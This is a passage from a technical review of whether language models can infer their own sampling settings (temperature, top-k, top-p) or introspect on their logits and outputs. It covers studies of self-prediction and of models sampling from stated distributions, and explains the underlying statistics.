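$$\sum_i z_{i,\text{drawn}} = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat\beta}[z_i], \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_{\hat\beta}(z_i)}}$$

Here the expectation and variance at position *i* are those of the drawn token's logit when the sampler uses inverse temperature β̂. The first equation comes from setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero. The second comes from its curvature. The variance at each position adds to this curvature, so larger variances make the log-likelihood fall faster as β moves away from β̂. If the variance averages 1, then 100 tokens give a standard error in β of 1/√100, or 0.1. The error in T is about T² times the error in β, so it is about 0.1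 near T = 1 and 0.4 at T = 2.

A variance of 1 is only a convenient example. The train example has a variance of 0.32 at T = 1, so a reader would need about 320 such positions to reach a standard error of 0.1. With two options, the variance is zero when they are exactly tied, because temperature doesn't affect a tie. It is also close to zero when one option is nearly certain, and it peaks at about 0.44 when the split is roughly 92 to 8.

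The formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence Song and colleagues' models had. Suppose a sentence has twelve tokens and the choice at each position is as open as in the train example. Starting from even odds, a reader who knew the logits would on average reach odds of about nine to one in favour of T = 0.5 over T = 1.5 if 0.5 were correct, and about 23 to one in favour of 1.5 if 1.5 were correct. A sentence such as "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" probably provides much less evidence, because most of its words are highly predictable from the earlier ones. The chance-level accuracy could therefore reflect a lack of evidence in some sentences and a failure to use it in others, and separating the two would require the logits.

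The calculation also shows what went wrong with the "crazy" prompts. A request for a crazy sentence raises the logits of strange words, so one would expect to draw them at any temperature. The estimate corrects for this by comparing each drawn token with the expected value for that prompt, but a reader who considers only how strange the sentence is does not.

Mikhaylovskiy tested the estimate on small and medium open-weight models. Each model wrote ten texts of 200 tokens at 25 temperatures between 0 and 2.4. When the same model wrote the text and supplied the logits, the estimates for most models were close to the true temperature in the middle of the range but systematically wrong at both ends. At low temperatures, the sampler produces the same text at many different settings, so it is impossible to tell from the text which setting was used. Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation yet for the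 errors at high temperatures.

Estimating a model's temperature from another model's logits gave mixed results. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated each other's temperatures reasonably well, especially within a family. In other pairs, the estimates were consistently too high, which Mikhaylovskiy attributes to the narrower distributions of fine-tuned models, particularly reasoning models. In some pairs, such as Gemma 3 1B estimating the temperature of Qwen3 14B, the estimates had almost no relationship to the actual temperature.

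A model's own logits are therefore often better evidence of its temperature than another model's. If a network could use them, it might have privileged access to its temperature compared with an outside model that sees only the text. However, Mikhaylovskiy's estimates came from separate software that read the logits and solved the equation. To make such an estimate itself, the network would have to track how each drawn token compared with the alternatives, combine these comparisons over hundreds of positions, and put the result into words. None of the temperature experiments shows a network doing this.

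### Detecting truncation, and where the evidence fails

Truncation leaves a different trace, the absence of improbable tokens. Without truncation, a text sampled at T = 1 would contain, on average, one token in twenty from the least likely 5 per cent of the probability at each position. The chance of seeing none in 60 tokens would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so their absence from a text of that length is moderately strong evidence that the sampler cuts off this tail. A single token from the tail would rule out a cut applied at every position.

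Real settings are harder to detect. A top-p of 0.95 discards at most 5 per cent of the probability, and often less, because the last token it keeps can bring the total well past 95 per cent. If the discarded share were 2 per cent, evidence of the same strength would take about 150 tokens. A low temperature also makes tail tokens rare, so either setting could produce a short text without any.

A model that must answer HIGH or LOW in its first token has no such evidence and can only guess from general knowledge, such as which temperatures are common. A reasoning model has more evidence because it generates many tokens before it answers. By the formula above, 10,000 tokens with an average variance of only 0.1 would determine 1/T to within about 0.03.

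More text helps a model estimate its temperature only if the current sampler drew that text at the current settings. A developer can prefill a reply by writing its opening and having the model continue. Unless the model can distinguish the prefilled words from sampled ones, they will affect its estimate too. A calm, factual opening would then suggest a low temperature even if the sampler were running at 1.5. Earlier turns can also mislead, because the operator may have changed the temperature or switched models since.

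Comșa and Shanahan raise the related objection that any model can be given another model's conversation and continue as though it had written the earlier replies. To reduce this problem, they asked for the sentence and the verdict in a single reply, which they treat as the work of a single entity. This helps with earlier turns but doesn't protect against a sentence prefilled within the reply.

### Why outsiders can do better

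Outside investigators can avoid most of these problems by sending the same prompt many times, because the first tokens of the responses are independent draws from almost the same distribution.

Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used repeated draws to recover top-k and top-p in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*. To estimate k, they asked the model for something with many possible answers, such as a random noun, and counted the different first words it produced. If hundreds of requests produce only the same 40 words, k is probably 40. In tests on open-weight models with k from 1 to 500, the average error ranged from 0.9 to 2.3, depending on the model.

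Top-p also limits the number of different words, but the limit depends on the prompt. Ippolito and colleagues could tell top-k from top-p by comparing a prompt with hundreds of plausible answers, such as adverbs, with one that has about a dozen, such as months. Top-k allows about the same number of words for both prompts, while top-p allows more adverbs than months. They estimated p by adding up the probabilities of the words that appeared, using a reference distribution from a similar model. The estimates were worse when the reference distribution differed from that of the model they were testing.

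They also tried the method on ChatGPT in its first weeks, around the end of 2022. When they repeatedly asked it to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Four prompts, with 115 to 500 replies each, gave estimates of p from 0.74 to 0.86, averaging 0.81. They could not check the result because OpenAI had not published the value. The numbers could also be missing for another reason, such as the network itself giving them almost no probability.

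These prompts would be a poor choice for measuring temperature. Their nearly equal token probabilities make it easy to count the surviving tokens, but temperature barely changes those probabilities. Naseh and colleagues also recovered the temperature, using the ratio between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which works only if the two differ. They also tested a defence that left an attacker's estimates of temperature and top-p wrong by about 0.1 on average.

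An outsider can choose the most informative prompt and keep collecting replies until the temperature estimate is precise enough. A model could do the same if it had a tool for sending requests to itself at its current settings. Comșa and Shanahan suggest something similar for uncertainty: a model would generate several answers that the user doesn't see and measure how much they agree. Ippolito and colleagues describe a text classifier that Tay and colleagues trained in 2020 to recognise the decoding method from a single generated text. A model that can't send requests to itself is closer to that classifier's position.

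### The report is also a sample

Even if a network estimates its temperature correctly, its report can be wrong, because the sampler draws the words of the report at that same temperature. Suppose the network gives the correct verdict odds of nine to one at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the sampler squares these odds to 81 to one, so the correct verdict appears 99 per cent of the time. At T = 2 it takes their square root, three to one, so the correct verdict appears 75 per cent of the time. With equally good evidence, a model is therefore less likely to report a high temperature correctly than a low one. This may explain the Gemini reply that ended in LOW after a paragraph of disconnected words, although the network may also have misjudged the text.

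The sampler can also produce a correct report when the network has no evidence of the temperature. In a constructed example, a prompt asks for the temperature in a single token. One token means LOW, and by agreement 1,000 other tokens all mean HIGH. The network gives each HIGH token a logit 6.9 below that of LOW, so at T = 1 LOW is about 1,000 times as likely as any one HIGH token, and the two answers are about equally likely overall.

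| Probability of LOW | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing discarded | 99.9% | 50% | 3% |
| Top-k of 20 | over 99.9% | 98% | 62% |

At T = 0.5, LOW is about a million times as likely as each HIGH token, so all 1,000 HIGH tokens together have a probability of only 0.1 per cent. At T = 2, LOW is only about 32 times as likely as each one, so the HIGH tokens are together much more likely than LOW. The answer is nearly always right at both temperatures, even though the network computes the same logits and has no text from which to infer the temperature. A top-k of 20 makes LOW the more likely answer even at T = 2, because it keeps LOW and only 19 of the HIGH tokens.

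With nothing discarded, this arrangement seems to satisfy the lightweight definition, provided that the sampler counts as part of the model. The report is accurate, and the temperature causes it. It does not give privileged access, because anyone who sends the same prompt can read the temperature from the same token. As with Singh and colleagues' threshold rule, the report responds reliably to a quantity that nothing in the network represents. Here, the prompt and the logits make the sampler's choice between two words depend on the temperature.

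An experimenter who recorded only the verdicts could mistake this for a model that knows its temperature. One safeguard, which Lovre used, is to generate the sample text at the temperature being tested and the verdict at a fixed temperature. The tested temperature can then affect the verdict only through the text the network reads.

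## Experiments on whether models know their own logits and outputs

The network never receives the temperature, but it computes the logits, which determine some facts about the output distribution at any temperature. These include which token is most likely and how the log-odds of one pair of tokens compare with those of another. A model that could report its logits could state these facts without knowing its sampling settings. It could report them only if some part of the network can use the logits after they are computed.

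### What the network can read back

At each position in the text, the network passes a list of numbers through its layers in order. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer can also use information from earlier positions, but only what the same layer received there. The output of layer 28 at one token therefore first reaches later tokens in layer 29, which leaves four layers to turn it into a report. The model computes the logits from the output of layer 32, and no layer at a later position can use that output or the logits. Only the drawn token returns to the first layer.

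To report on its logits, a model must therefore use the unfinished prediction from an earlier layer or repeat the calculation. Using an earlier layer leaves more layers to produce the report, but that layer contains less of the final prediction.

Probabilities are harder to report than log-odds because they also require the softmax total over the whole vocabulary, which the sampler, not the network, calculates.

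A model's intermediate layers contain information about upcoming tokens. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained a linear predictor on the values in layer 28 of Llama 2 7B to forecast tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The forecasts were more accurate for a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer, than for the base model. Because the separate predictor made these forecasts, they do not show that the model can put the same information into words.

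### The question and the context it asks about

Suppose a prompt asks a model to name a colour, red or blue, and the network gives "red" a probability of 0.7. To learn this figure, a user might ask, "If someone told you to name a colour, red or blue, how often would you say red?" This question is a different prompt, so the logits at the start of the reply favour words such as "about" or "probably". The network can answer it without computing how it would have responded to the original prompt.

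If *x* is the original prompt and *g*(*x*) is a question about it, then

$$\text{the fact in question is } f(x), \qquad \text{but the report comes from } f(g(x))$$

Next-token training makes *f*(*x*) a good continuation of *x*, but it does little to make *f*(*g*(*x*)) describe *f*(*x*), because text people wrote before the model existed contains no record of the model's outputs. Quoting the prompt inside the question doesn't reproduce the original calculation, because different words come before the quoted prompt, and after its last word, "blue", the network predicts a comma and the rest of the question.

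A model could still answer correctly by self-simulation, or internally repeating the calculation it would perform for *x*. It could also rely on general knowledge of what language models or people tend to say. An outside model has the same general knowledge, so experimenters usually compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

Questions about a reply the model has already given are easier in one respect, because the network computed *f*(*x*) earlier in the same text and later positions can use the intermediate results of that computation. In most experiments, however, the questions are about replies the model has not given.

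### Comparing judgements with log-odds

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, a separate study from the elephant replication, compared models' answers directly with their log-odds. They tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and did no further training. For each pair of words or sentences, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two options:

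$$D = \ln P(w_1 \mid x) - \ln P(w_2 \mid x)$$

To compute the prompted measure, *M*, they labelled the options 1 and 2 and asked the model which was the better sentence or continuation. *M* is the log-odds of the token "1" against "2" in the reply, averaged over both orders of the options.

Neither measure involves a sampler. If the options are single tokens, a temperature would divide every *D* by the same number, which wouldn't change the correlation between *D* and *M* across many pairs. For whole sentences this holds only approximately, because temperature rescales the probabilities separately at each token. The study therefore comes close to testing what a model can still know about its output distribution when its temperature is hidden.

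The first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The models usually chose the grammatical sentence, both in their prompted answers and by their log-odds, so they evidently understood the question. But the two measures often disagreed about which pairs were hard. On 294 pairs where the models' choices differed, the correlation between a model's prompted answers and its own log-odds was never above 0.25.

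Song and colleagues then correlated each model's prompted answers with every other model's log-odds. The correlations with unrelated models were only about 0.03 lower than the correlation with the model's own log-odds. The answers predicted a near-twin, which differed only in the random numbers used to start training, about as well as they predicted the model itself. In a second experiment, they asked models for the better next word in 4,000 items, which included encyclopaedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random word sequences. They again found no advantage for the model itself after accounting for similarity between models, even when they analysed only the largest models.

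A short calculation shows how much this rules out. Suppose that a model's answers are a noisy reading of its own log-odds and that the noise has nothing to do with any other model. The correlation of model A's answers with model B's log-odds is then

$$\mathrm{corr}(M_A, D_B) = \mathrm{corr}(M_A, D_A)\times \mathrm{corr}(D_A, D_B)$$

If model A's answers correlate at 0.2 with its own log-odds, and A's log-odds correlate at 0.5 with model B's, then A's answers should correlate at 0.1 with B's log-odds. This correlation falls smoothly as the models become less similar, with no extra jump when B is A itself. In their main test, Song and colleagues looked for such a jump after controlling for similarity, so the test could miss a model that was reading its own logits imperfectly.

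Stronger evidence comes from another part of their analysis. In the grammar experiment, pairs of unrelated models had correlations about 0.05 higher, relative to a model paired with itself, than the models' similarity predicted. Knowledge of English that all the models share would produce this excess, but a noisy reading of a model's own logits would not.

The conclusion is limited, though, because the prompts asked which option was better, not which one the model was more likely to produce. As Wagner and Abend argue, a model can have good reasons to answer these two questions differently. The results show that models' judgements about language are not reports of their own probabilities, but they don't show how a model would answer if asked for those probabilities directly.

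### Predicting the next words

Earlier research had found that models could predict their own behaviour, at least after training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They also trained a second model on the same examples to predict the same properties of the first model's replies, but it was less accurate than the first model.

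The correct answers came from replies at temperature 0, so each prompt had a single correct answer. The models did poorly on questions about longer outputs, as one would expect if they had to simulate the whole reply in a single pass through the network.

Song and colleagues object that the second model may have been a poor match for the first. Models trained on different data behave differently, and a set of examples may not be enough for one model to learn all of another's behavior. Binder and colleagues gave both models the same examples but did not control for how similar the models already were.

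Post-training also complicates these experiments because it makes replies easier for anyone to predict. Li and colleagues found that RLHF models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. When they sampled 100 replies to each of 80 short prompts at a top-p of 0.9, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in an average of 60 per cent of the RLHF model's replies. They also found that the base model predicted the RLHF model's future tokens better than the RLHF model predicted the base model's. High accuracy in self-prediction may therefore reflect predictable text, and only the margin over other predictors suggests self-knowledge.

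Naphade and colleagues measured that margin without fine-tuning, in a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. One test gave a model a creative writing request and asked it to predict, without reasoning, a particular word of its reply, usually the first, second or third. The model scored a point only if its prediction matched the word exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation.

The prompt had to specify that the reply would be "at temperature 0". At a higher temperature, the third word can vary between replies, so the question has no single correct answer. If each of the first three words is a single token and the top token has a probability of 0.7 every time, the chance of drawing all three is 34 per cent at T = 1. It rises to 60 per cent at T = 0.5 if each token has only one alternative. A model that scored perfectly on this test would know its greedy reply but not necessarily how likely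 that reply was.

A model can also predict its first word without self-knowledge. It only has to start carrying out the writing request, and the first word it produces is likely to match. Predicting the second or third word requires more, because the model has to work out the start of the reply without writing it.

In another experiment from the same paper, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to produce arbitrary words in the first or second position of its replies. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, and its accuracy rose even though its training had not included such questions. They read this as introspection that emerges without explicit training. The simpler explanation is that the model had learned to associate each prompt with a word and produced that word whenever the prompt appeared, including inside a question. They also restricted its answers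 to the 50 words used in training.

In the main comparison, which covers all four tests in the benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In the benchmark, models also had to predict the outcome of their reasoning, identify the prompt behind a text they had written, and guess a secret word from their own clues.

The advantage seems to be limited to two of the four tests. The results table includes a row labelled "Self Introspection", which presumably gives the average score of models predicting themselves. The score in that row for word prediction is 54.6 per cent, compared with an average of 52.3 per cent for the ten named models (calculated from the table). For predicting the outcome of reasoning, the figures are 69 and 62 per cent. The self-prediction score is lower on the other two tests, by about 4 points for identifying prompts and 1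 point for guessing words. The comparison does not control for similarity between models, so Song and colleagues' objection to the earlier study applies here too.

### Predicting where reasoning will end

The reasoning test used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, on which three other models had disagreed strongly. The model reasoned through each dilemma ten times and ended each run by writing a probability for each action. Naphade and colleagues averaged the probabilities across the ten runs. In separate runs, the model predicted without reasoning which probabilities it would write after reasoning. For comparison, it also immediately answered the dilemma itself.

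These averages summarize numbers the model writes, not how often it chooses each answer, so the prediction target may be a poor guide to what the model would do. A model that writes "0.7" for action A in every run might choose A every time if it had to act, or only half the time. The paper gives a temperature of 0 as the default for most of its tests. If that applied here too, repeating the reasoning ten times would mostly have measured small numerical variations, not the spread of answers at an ordinary temperature.

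GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the probabilities after reasoning than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows quickly when a forecast gives a low probability to a likely outcome. They concluded that the model has access to its later decisions before it reasons.

Cautious predictions also tend to score better on this measure, which may account for part of the result. Suppose the probability after reasoning is 0.6 and the immediate answer is 0.9, which gives a divergence of 0.31. A prediction of 0.7 reduces it to 0.023, but a model that wrote 0.5 for every dilemma would score slightly better here, at 0.020. Asking a model to predict the outcome of careful reasoning could make it write less extreme numbers without giving it any knowledge of that outcome.

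An analysis of Qwen3-32B fits this reading. When the prompt asked for a prediction, one of the model's late layers spread its attention over more of the dilemma's text. In one example, copying this attention pattern into the run where the model answered immediately produced 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two answers. Naphade and colleagues suggest that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, which would improve the answer without requiring any self-knowledge.

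### Summarising the answer distribution

In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe their whole distribution of answers to a question. For a question about the main city of France, a good description might be "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille". They tested 20 open-weight models on 1,000 questions from each of three factual datasets.

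To score a summary, they first sampled 50 answers to the question at temperature 1. They then took a fresh answer, hid one of its words, and had a second model guess the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses should match. The score is the average distance between them, so a lower score is better.

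The baseline was the model's greedy answer, with no mention of alternatives. The table gives scores in thousandths.

| Model | Greedy answer | Summary in one step | Summary after reasoning about the options | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

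When larger models tried to describe their answer distribution from the question alone, their summaries usually scored worse than their greedy answers. Models trained to reason did no better. QwQ 32B, for example, scored 105 for its summary and 96 for its greedy answer (lower is better). But when Kirchhof and colleagues gave each model 20 of its own sampled answers to summarise, the summary scored better than the greedy answer for nearly every model. People who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored about the same as the model did. The models could therefore summarise their answers well when given samples, but lacked the information to do so from the question alone.

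The greedy answer is a strong baseline because, when a model always gives the same answer, that answer is enough to describe its outputs. Qwen2.5 72B did this on about half of the questions. On 36 per cent of questions, its summary mentioned several answers even though all its sampled answers agreed. A plausible explanation is that the model listed answers that might be correct rather than answers it would produce.

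The score is better at detecting missing answers than wrong proportions. It distinguished good summaries from false ones in 99.8 per cent of cases, but a summary that identified the most likely answer scored higher than a plain list of the same answers in only 74 per cent. The poor results therefore mainly concern which answers a model might give. Testing whether it knows their exact probabilities would require a more sensitive measure.

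Summarising samples also accounts for the hidden settings if the samples come from the sampler in use. Samples drawn at T = 1 would usually suggest more variety than users see in a deployment at T = 0.5. The method takes longer, at about 4.5 seconds per question in these tests compared with 1.6 for a greedy answer.

### Recognising a word as its own

A model that has produced a word can, in principle, compare it with the prediction it made just before. Lindsey tested this on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

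The models could have concluded this from the text alone, since "bread" was an odd response to the sentence. To find out whether they also used their earlier internal activity, Lindsey changed that activity. He recorded the model's activity when a prompt asked about bread, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to its activity at the positions where it had read the sentence. With the text unchanged, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of the word.

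Three controls support the result. Adding a pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the network in general does not explain it. Adding the "bread" pattern after the prefilled word, in the turn where the question appeared, also failed to produce the effect. In separate trials, the model could still copy the sentence accurately, so the pattern had not simply replaced the text. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, sampling replies at temperature 1. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, though many other Claude models showed some.

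Lindsey concludes that some models check a word against their earlier prediction of it, which is available to later positions in unfinished form. The experiment shows that earlier activity affects the verdict, but shows less clearly that this activity is the prediction itself. The experiment added the pattern at the sentence's positions, not just at the position where the network predicted the reply. A network that recomputed which word the sentence suggested would also use those altered positions, so "bread" would fit better in that case too.

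*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* traced how a change to a model's activity at one token can affect what the model later reports. The researchers altered the activity at one of ten tokens, or at none, and asked the model which one they had altered. Averaged over several ways of labelling the tokens, three small open-weight models identified the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent by chance. One group of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, affected whether the model reported a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position.

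This is evidence that a network can report some information about its earlier activity. But the models were unreliable. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly reported no change in only 13 per cent of the unaltered runs. The disturbance was also artificial and may be much easier to detect than an ordinary difference between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6.

### What such a check could reveal about the sampler

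To estimate its temperature, a model would have to precisely compare the drawn tokens with its earlier predictions. Lindsey's test required only a rough comparison, because a random word is far less likely than almost anything the sampler would draw.

A rough check would miss most differences in temperature. In the made-up coin example, the 100,000 junk tokens together make up one draw in a thousand at T = 1 and practically none at T = 0.5. A reply with 500 such positions would contain half a junk token on average at T = 1, so if the check detected only junk tokens, finding none would be weak evidence about which of the two temperatures was in use. At T = 1.5 they make up about a quarter of draws, so the check would quickly reveal a very high temperature unless top-k or top-p had removed them.

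Even then, the model would know only that its text contained words it had not expected. A high temperature, a logit bias, or a user who prefilled part of the reply could have produced them. In Lindsey's test, the unexpected words were prefilled, but a model that attributed every unexpected word to a prefill would be wrong whenever the sampler had drawn the word.

### Why the results differ

The studies asked for different kinds of knowledge, fixed different settings and used different comparisons.

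| Study | What the model had to report | Settings behind the correct answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The better of two words or sentences | None; log-odds taken from the network | Other models, allowing for similarity |
| Binder and colleagues | A property of its reply | T = 0 | A model trained on the same replies |
| Naphade and colleagues, words | A word near the start of its reply | T = 0, stated in the prompt | Average of other models |
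| Naphade and colleagues, dilemmas | The probabilities it would write after reasoning | Ten runs; T = 0 is the usual default | Other models, and its immediate answer |
| Kirchhof and colleagues | Its possible answers | 50 samples at T = 1 | Its greedy answer |
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness* | Whether it meant to say a word | None; Lindsey chose the word | The same model without the added pattern |

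Differences between the tasks seem to explain much of the conflict between the results. Models do best when they can answer a question about their reply by producing part of it, as when the question is about the first word. They do worse when the answer would require several alternative replies, because one pass through the network processes the text of only one prompt. In the grammar experiments, a model could answer well without using its own probabilities.

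Differences in controls explain some of the remaining disagreement. The studies with positive results on self-prediction compared a model with others that may differ from it in many ways, whereas the negative result comes from the only study that controlled for similarity between models. Lindsey thinks that models really are better at predicting themselves, because each has access to the concepts it has learned, but that this need not involve any awareness of their own processing. This is compatible with self-simulation, in which a model answers a question about *x* by doing part of what it would do for *x*. Such a model can predict itself better than other models can, even if no part of it represents its own probabilities.

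The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. The most capable Claude models did best in the prefill test, but Song and colleagues found no advantage even among the largest models they tested. In Kirchhof and colleagues' tests, the larger models' summaries fell further behind their greedy answers. None of these experiments covers the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Outside researchers cannot read those models' logits, so they would need the developers' help to repeat the comparison with log-odds.

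## How much of the sampling error the settings explain

The self-prediction experiments compared a model's words with a distribution that its logits had already determined. Other researchers reverse the task by stating a distribution in the prompt and asking the model to draw one outcome from it. They repeat the request hundreds of times and compare the results with the target distribution. Because they know the target and usually control the sampler, they can separate errors in the network's logits from distortions introduced by the sampler.

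Write *r* for the target, *p* for the model's unmodified distribution over the outcomes, and *q* for the distribution after the settings have acted. The total variation distances between them satisfy

$$\big|\mathrm{TV}(p,r)-\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(q,r) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p,r)+\mathrm{TV}(q,p)$$

Here TV(*p*, *r*) is the error in the logits and TV(*q*, *p*) is the distortion from the settings. The two can add up or cancel. At T = 1 with no tokens discarded, *q* equals *p*, so the logits account for the whole error.

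In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked models at T = 1 to write long lists of numbers with stated frequencies, one of which was 70 per cent. When the results are converted to total variation distance, the numbers Qwen2.5-7B wrote were about 0.01 from its average token probabilities but 0.32 from the target. Almost all of the error was therefore in the model's probabilities, which sampling reproduced closely.

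A biased coin shows how the two errors interact. Arabi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one flip. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. After they trained it to sample from stated distributions, that probability fell to 0.041. The other columns of the table are calculated, assuming heads and tails are the only options.

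| Probability of heads (target 0.005) | Greedy | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.78 | 0.678 | 0.59 |
| After training | 0 | 0.005 | 0.041 | 0.17 |
| Perfect logits | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

Before training, the network wrongly ranks heads above tails, and no temperature can reverse that ranking. Even an infinite temperature would only lower the probability of heads to 0.5. After training, the ranking is right and the temperature matters much more. At T = 2, the sampler adds an error of 0.13 to the 0.036 already in the logits. At T = 0.6, the sampler's error happens to cancel the error in the logits almost exactly.

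### Sweeping the settings

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu and colleagues tested whether any ordinary setting could correct a model's draws. They took 1,024 independent samples for each target distribution, such as the digits 0 to 9 with equal chances or a Gaussian (bell curve). A statistical test gave the p-value, which is the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much. By convention, a sampler fails if the p-value is below 0.05.

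Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to no limit, changing one setting at a time and leaving the others at their recommended values. The samples failed the statistical test at every setting. The p-values for the uniform target stayed close to zero, and the highest for the Gaussian was 7.02 × 10⁻⁸, at T = 1.8. Because the samples moved closer to the target at high temperatures, the team also tried temperatures between 2.5 and 10. The samples still failed, and the models increasingly failed to follow the required answer format or produced enormous numbers.

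These tests show that no setting made the samples match the target distribution, but they don't measure how much any setting helped. A setting could remove most of a large error and still fail, because with 1,024 draws the test often detects even small errors. For example, a sampler that gave five of the digits 11.2 per cent each and the other five 8.8 per cent each would fail about four times in five, although its total variation distance from the target is only 0.06 (calculated).

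Reasoning also limits what the sweep can show. In the main experiments the models reasoned before answering and had often settled on a number by the end, so temperature affected the answer mainly by changing the reasoning. To measure the choice of number directly, Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the first token. Qwen3-8B gave one digit 66 per cent and another 31 per cent, and four digits received less than 0.01 per cent each. Its base model gave every digit between 5 and 14 per cent. The distance from the uniform target works out at 0.77 for the post-trained model and 0.12 for the base model. Both figures are at T = 1, where the sampler adds nothing to the distance.

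In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 times. When the stated probability was 0.45, the model answered "1" only twice. Across the whole range, it almost never answered "1" when the stated probability was below a half and almost always did when it was above. A hidden sampling setting could produce the same pattern, since a network with perfect logits would answer this way under greedy decoding.

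Researchers at the company Biostate AI suspected that a low default temperature caused the step, so they raised the temperature to 2, the maximum. With perfect logits, a target of 0.45 would then have come out at about 0.47. The step hardly changed, so greedy decoding was not the cause. Seven other models also produced a step at their default settings. The work is a preprint, and its 100 calls per point give only rough frequencies, but sampling noise cannot explain two answers where 45 were expected. A developer could not repeat the temperature check on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores any temperature setting.

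The step would also appear if the models treated the request as one of Wagner and Abend's guessing tasks, in which the more likely outcome is always the right answer.

### The most that temperature could repair

Arabi and colleagues measured how much closer a well-chosen temperature can bring samples to a target distribution. They used 100 targets from five families of distributions, such as the highest roll among several dice, and drew 500 samples for each target. Even a perfect sampler's 500 draws would differ slightly from the target, so they subtracted that expected distance and called the rest "excess" distance.

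| Temperature | Median excess distance |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.904 |
| T = 1 | 0.589 |
| Best single value for all targets, 2.76 | 0.514 |
| Best value for each target | 0.478 |

The temperatures in the last two rows were chosen using the right answers, so these rows give upper limits on how much error temperature can remove. Choosing a separate temperature for each target removes 19 per cent of the error at T = 1. That part is an error of scale, where the logits are too far apart or too close together. No choice of temperature would remove the remaining 81 per cent.

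A network that learned its temperature would gain even less in this test. Correcting for the temperature would only return it to the distribution at T = 1, where the error is 0.589, and reducing the error further would require better logits.

No choice of temperature reduces the error much, but greedy decoding raises it from 0.589 to 0.904. About a third of the error under greedy decoding therefore comes from the setting.

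On tasks with a handful of options, using the best of four temperatures helped by different amounts. It lowered the median excess distance from 0.33 to 0.25 for draws from an urn with stated proportions of coloured balls, but only from 0.26 to 0.25 for stated distributions of survey answers. Removing invalid answers and rescaling the rest didn't help on the 100 harder targets either, where the error rose slightly to 0.600.

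This is because, on the hardest Poisson targets (counts of random events), the untrained model's draws averaged about a tenth of the correct mean. Nearly all its probability was on numbers the target almost never produces. Flattening such a distribution spreads some probability towards the right region but cannot centre it there.

GPT-4o had the opposite problem in one test, where it favored the more probable answer but far too strongly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls, and when they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B in all 200.

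The logits of A and B differed by 14.75, but a 70 to 30 split needs a difference of 0.85. A temperature of about 17 would give that split, but OpenAI's limit was 2, at which B would still appear only once in about 1,600 draws (calculated). Even without that limit, a temperature of 17 would not work in practice, because improbable tokens from the rest of the vocabulary could easily take most of the probability from both answers.

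Without the instruction, A led B by 6.5. Stating the distribution widened that gap, so the instruction evidently strengthened the model's preference for A.

### Where the errors in the logits come from

The sampler receives only logits and settings, so if changing the prompt alters the results while the settings stay the same, the network caused the change. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose uniformly from "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", and it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right".

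Post-training seems to cause much of the error. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions at T = 1 and top-p = 1, using five targets with two to five outcomes each. The table gives the average total variation distance over 200 calls per target. A perfect sampler would score about 0.04 (calculated).

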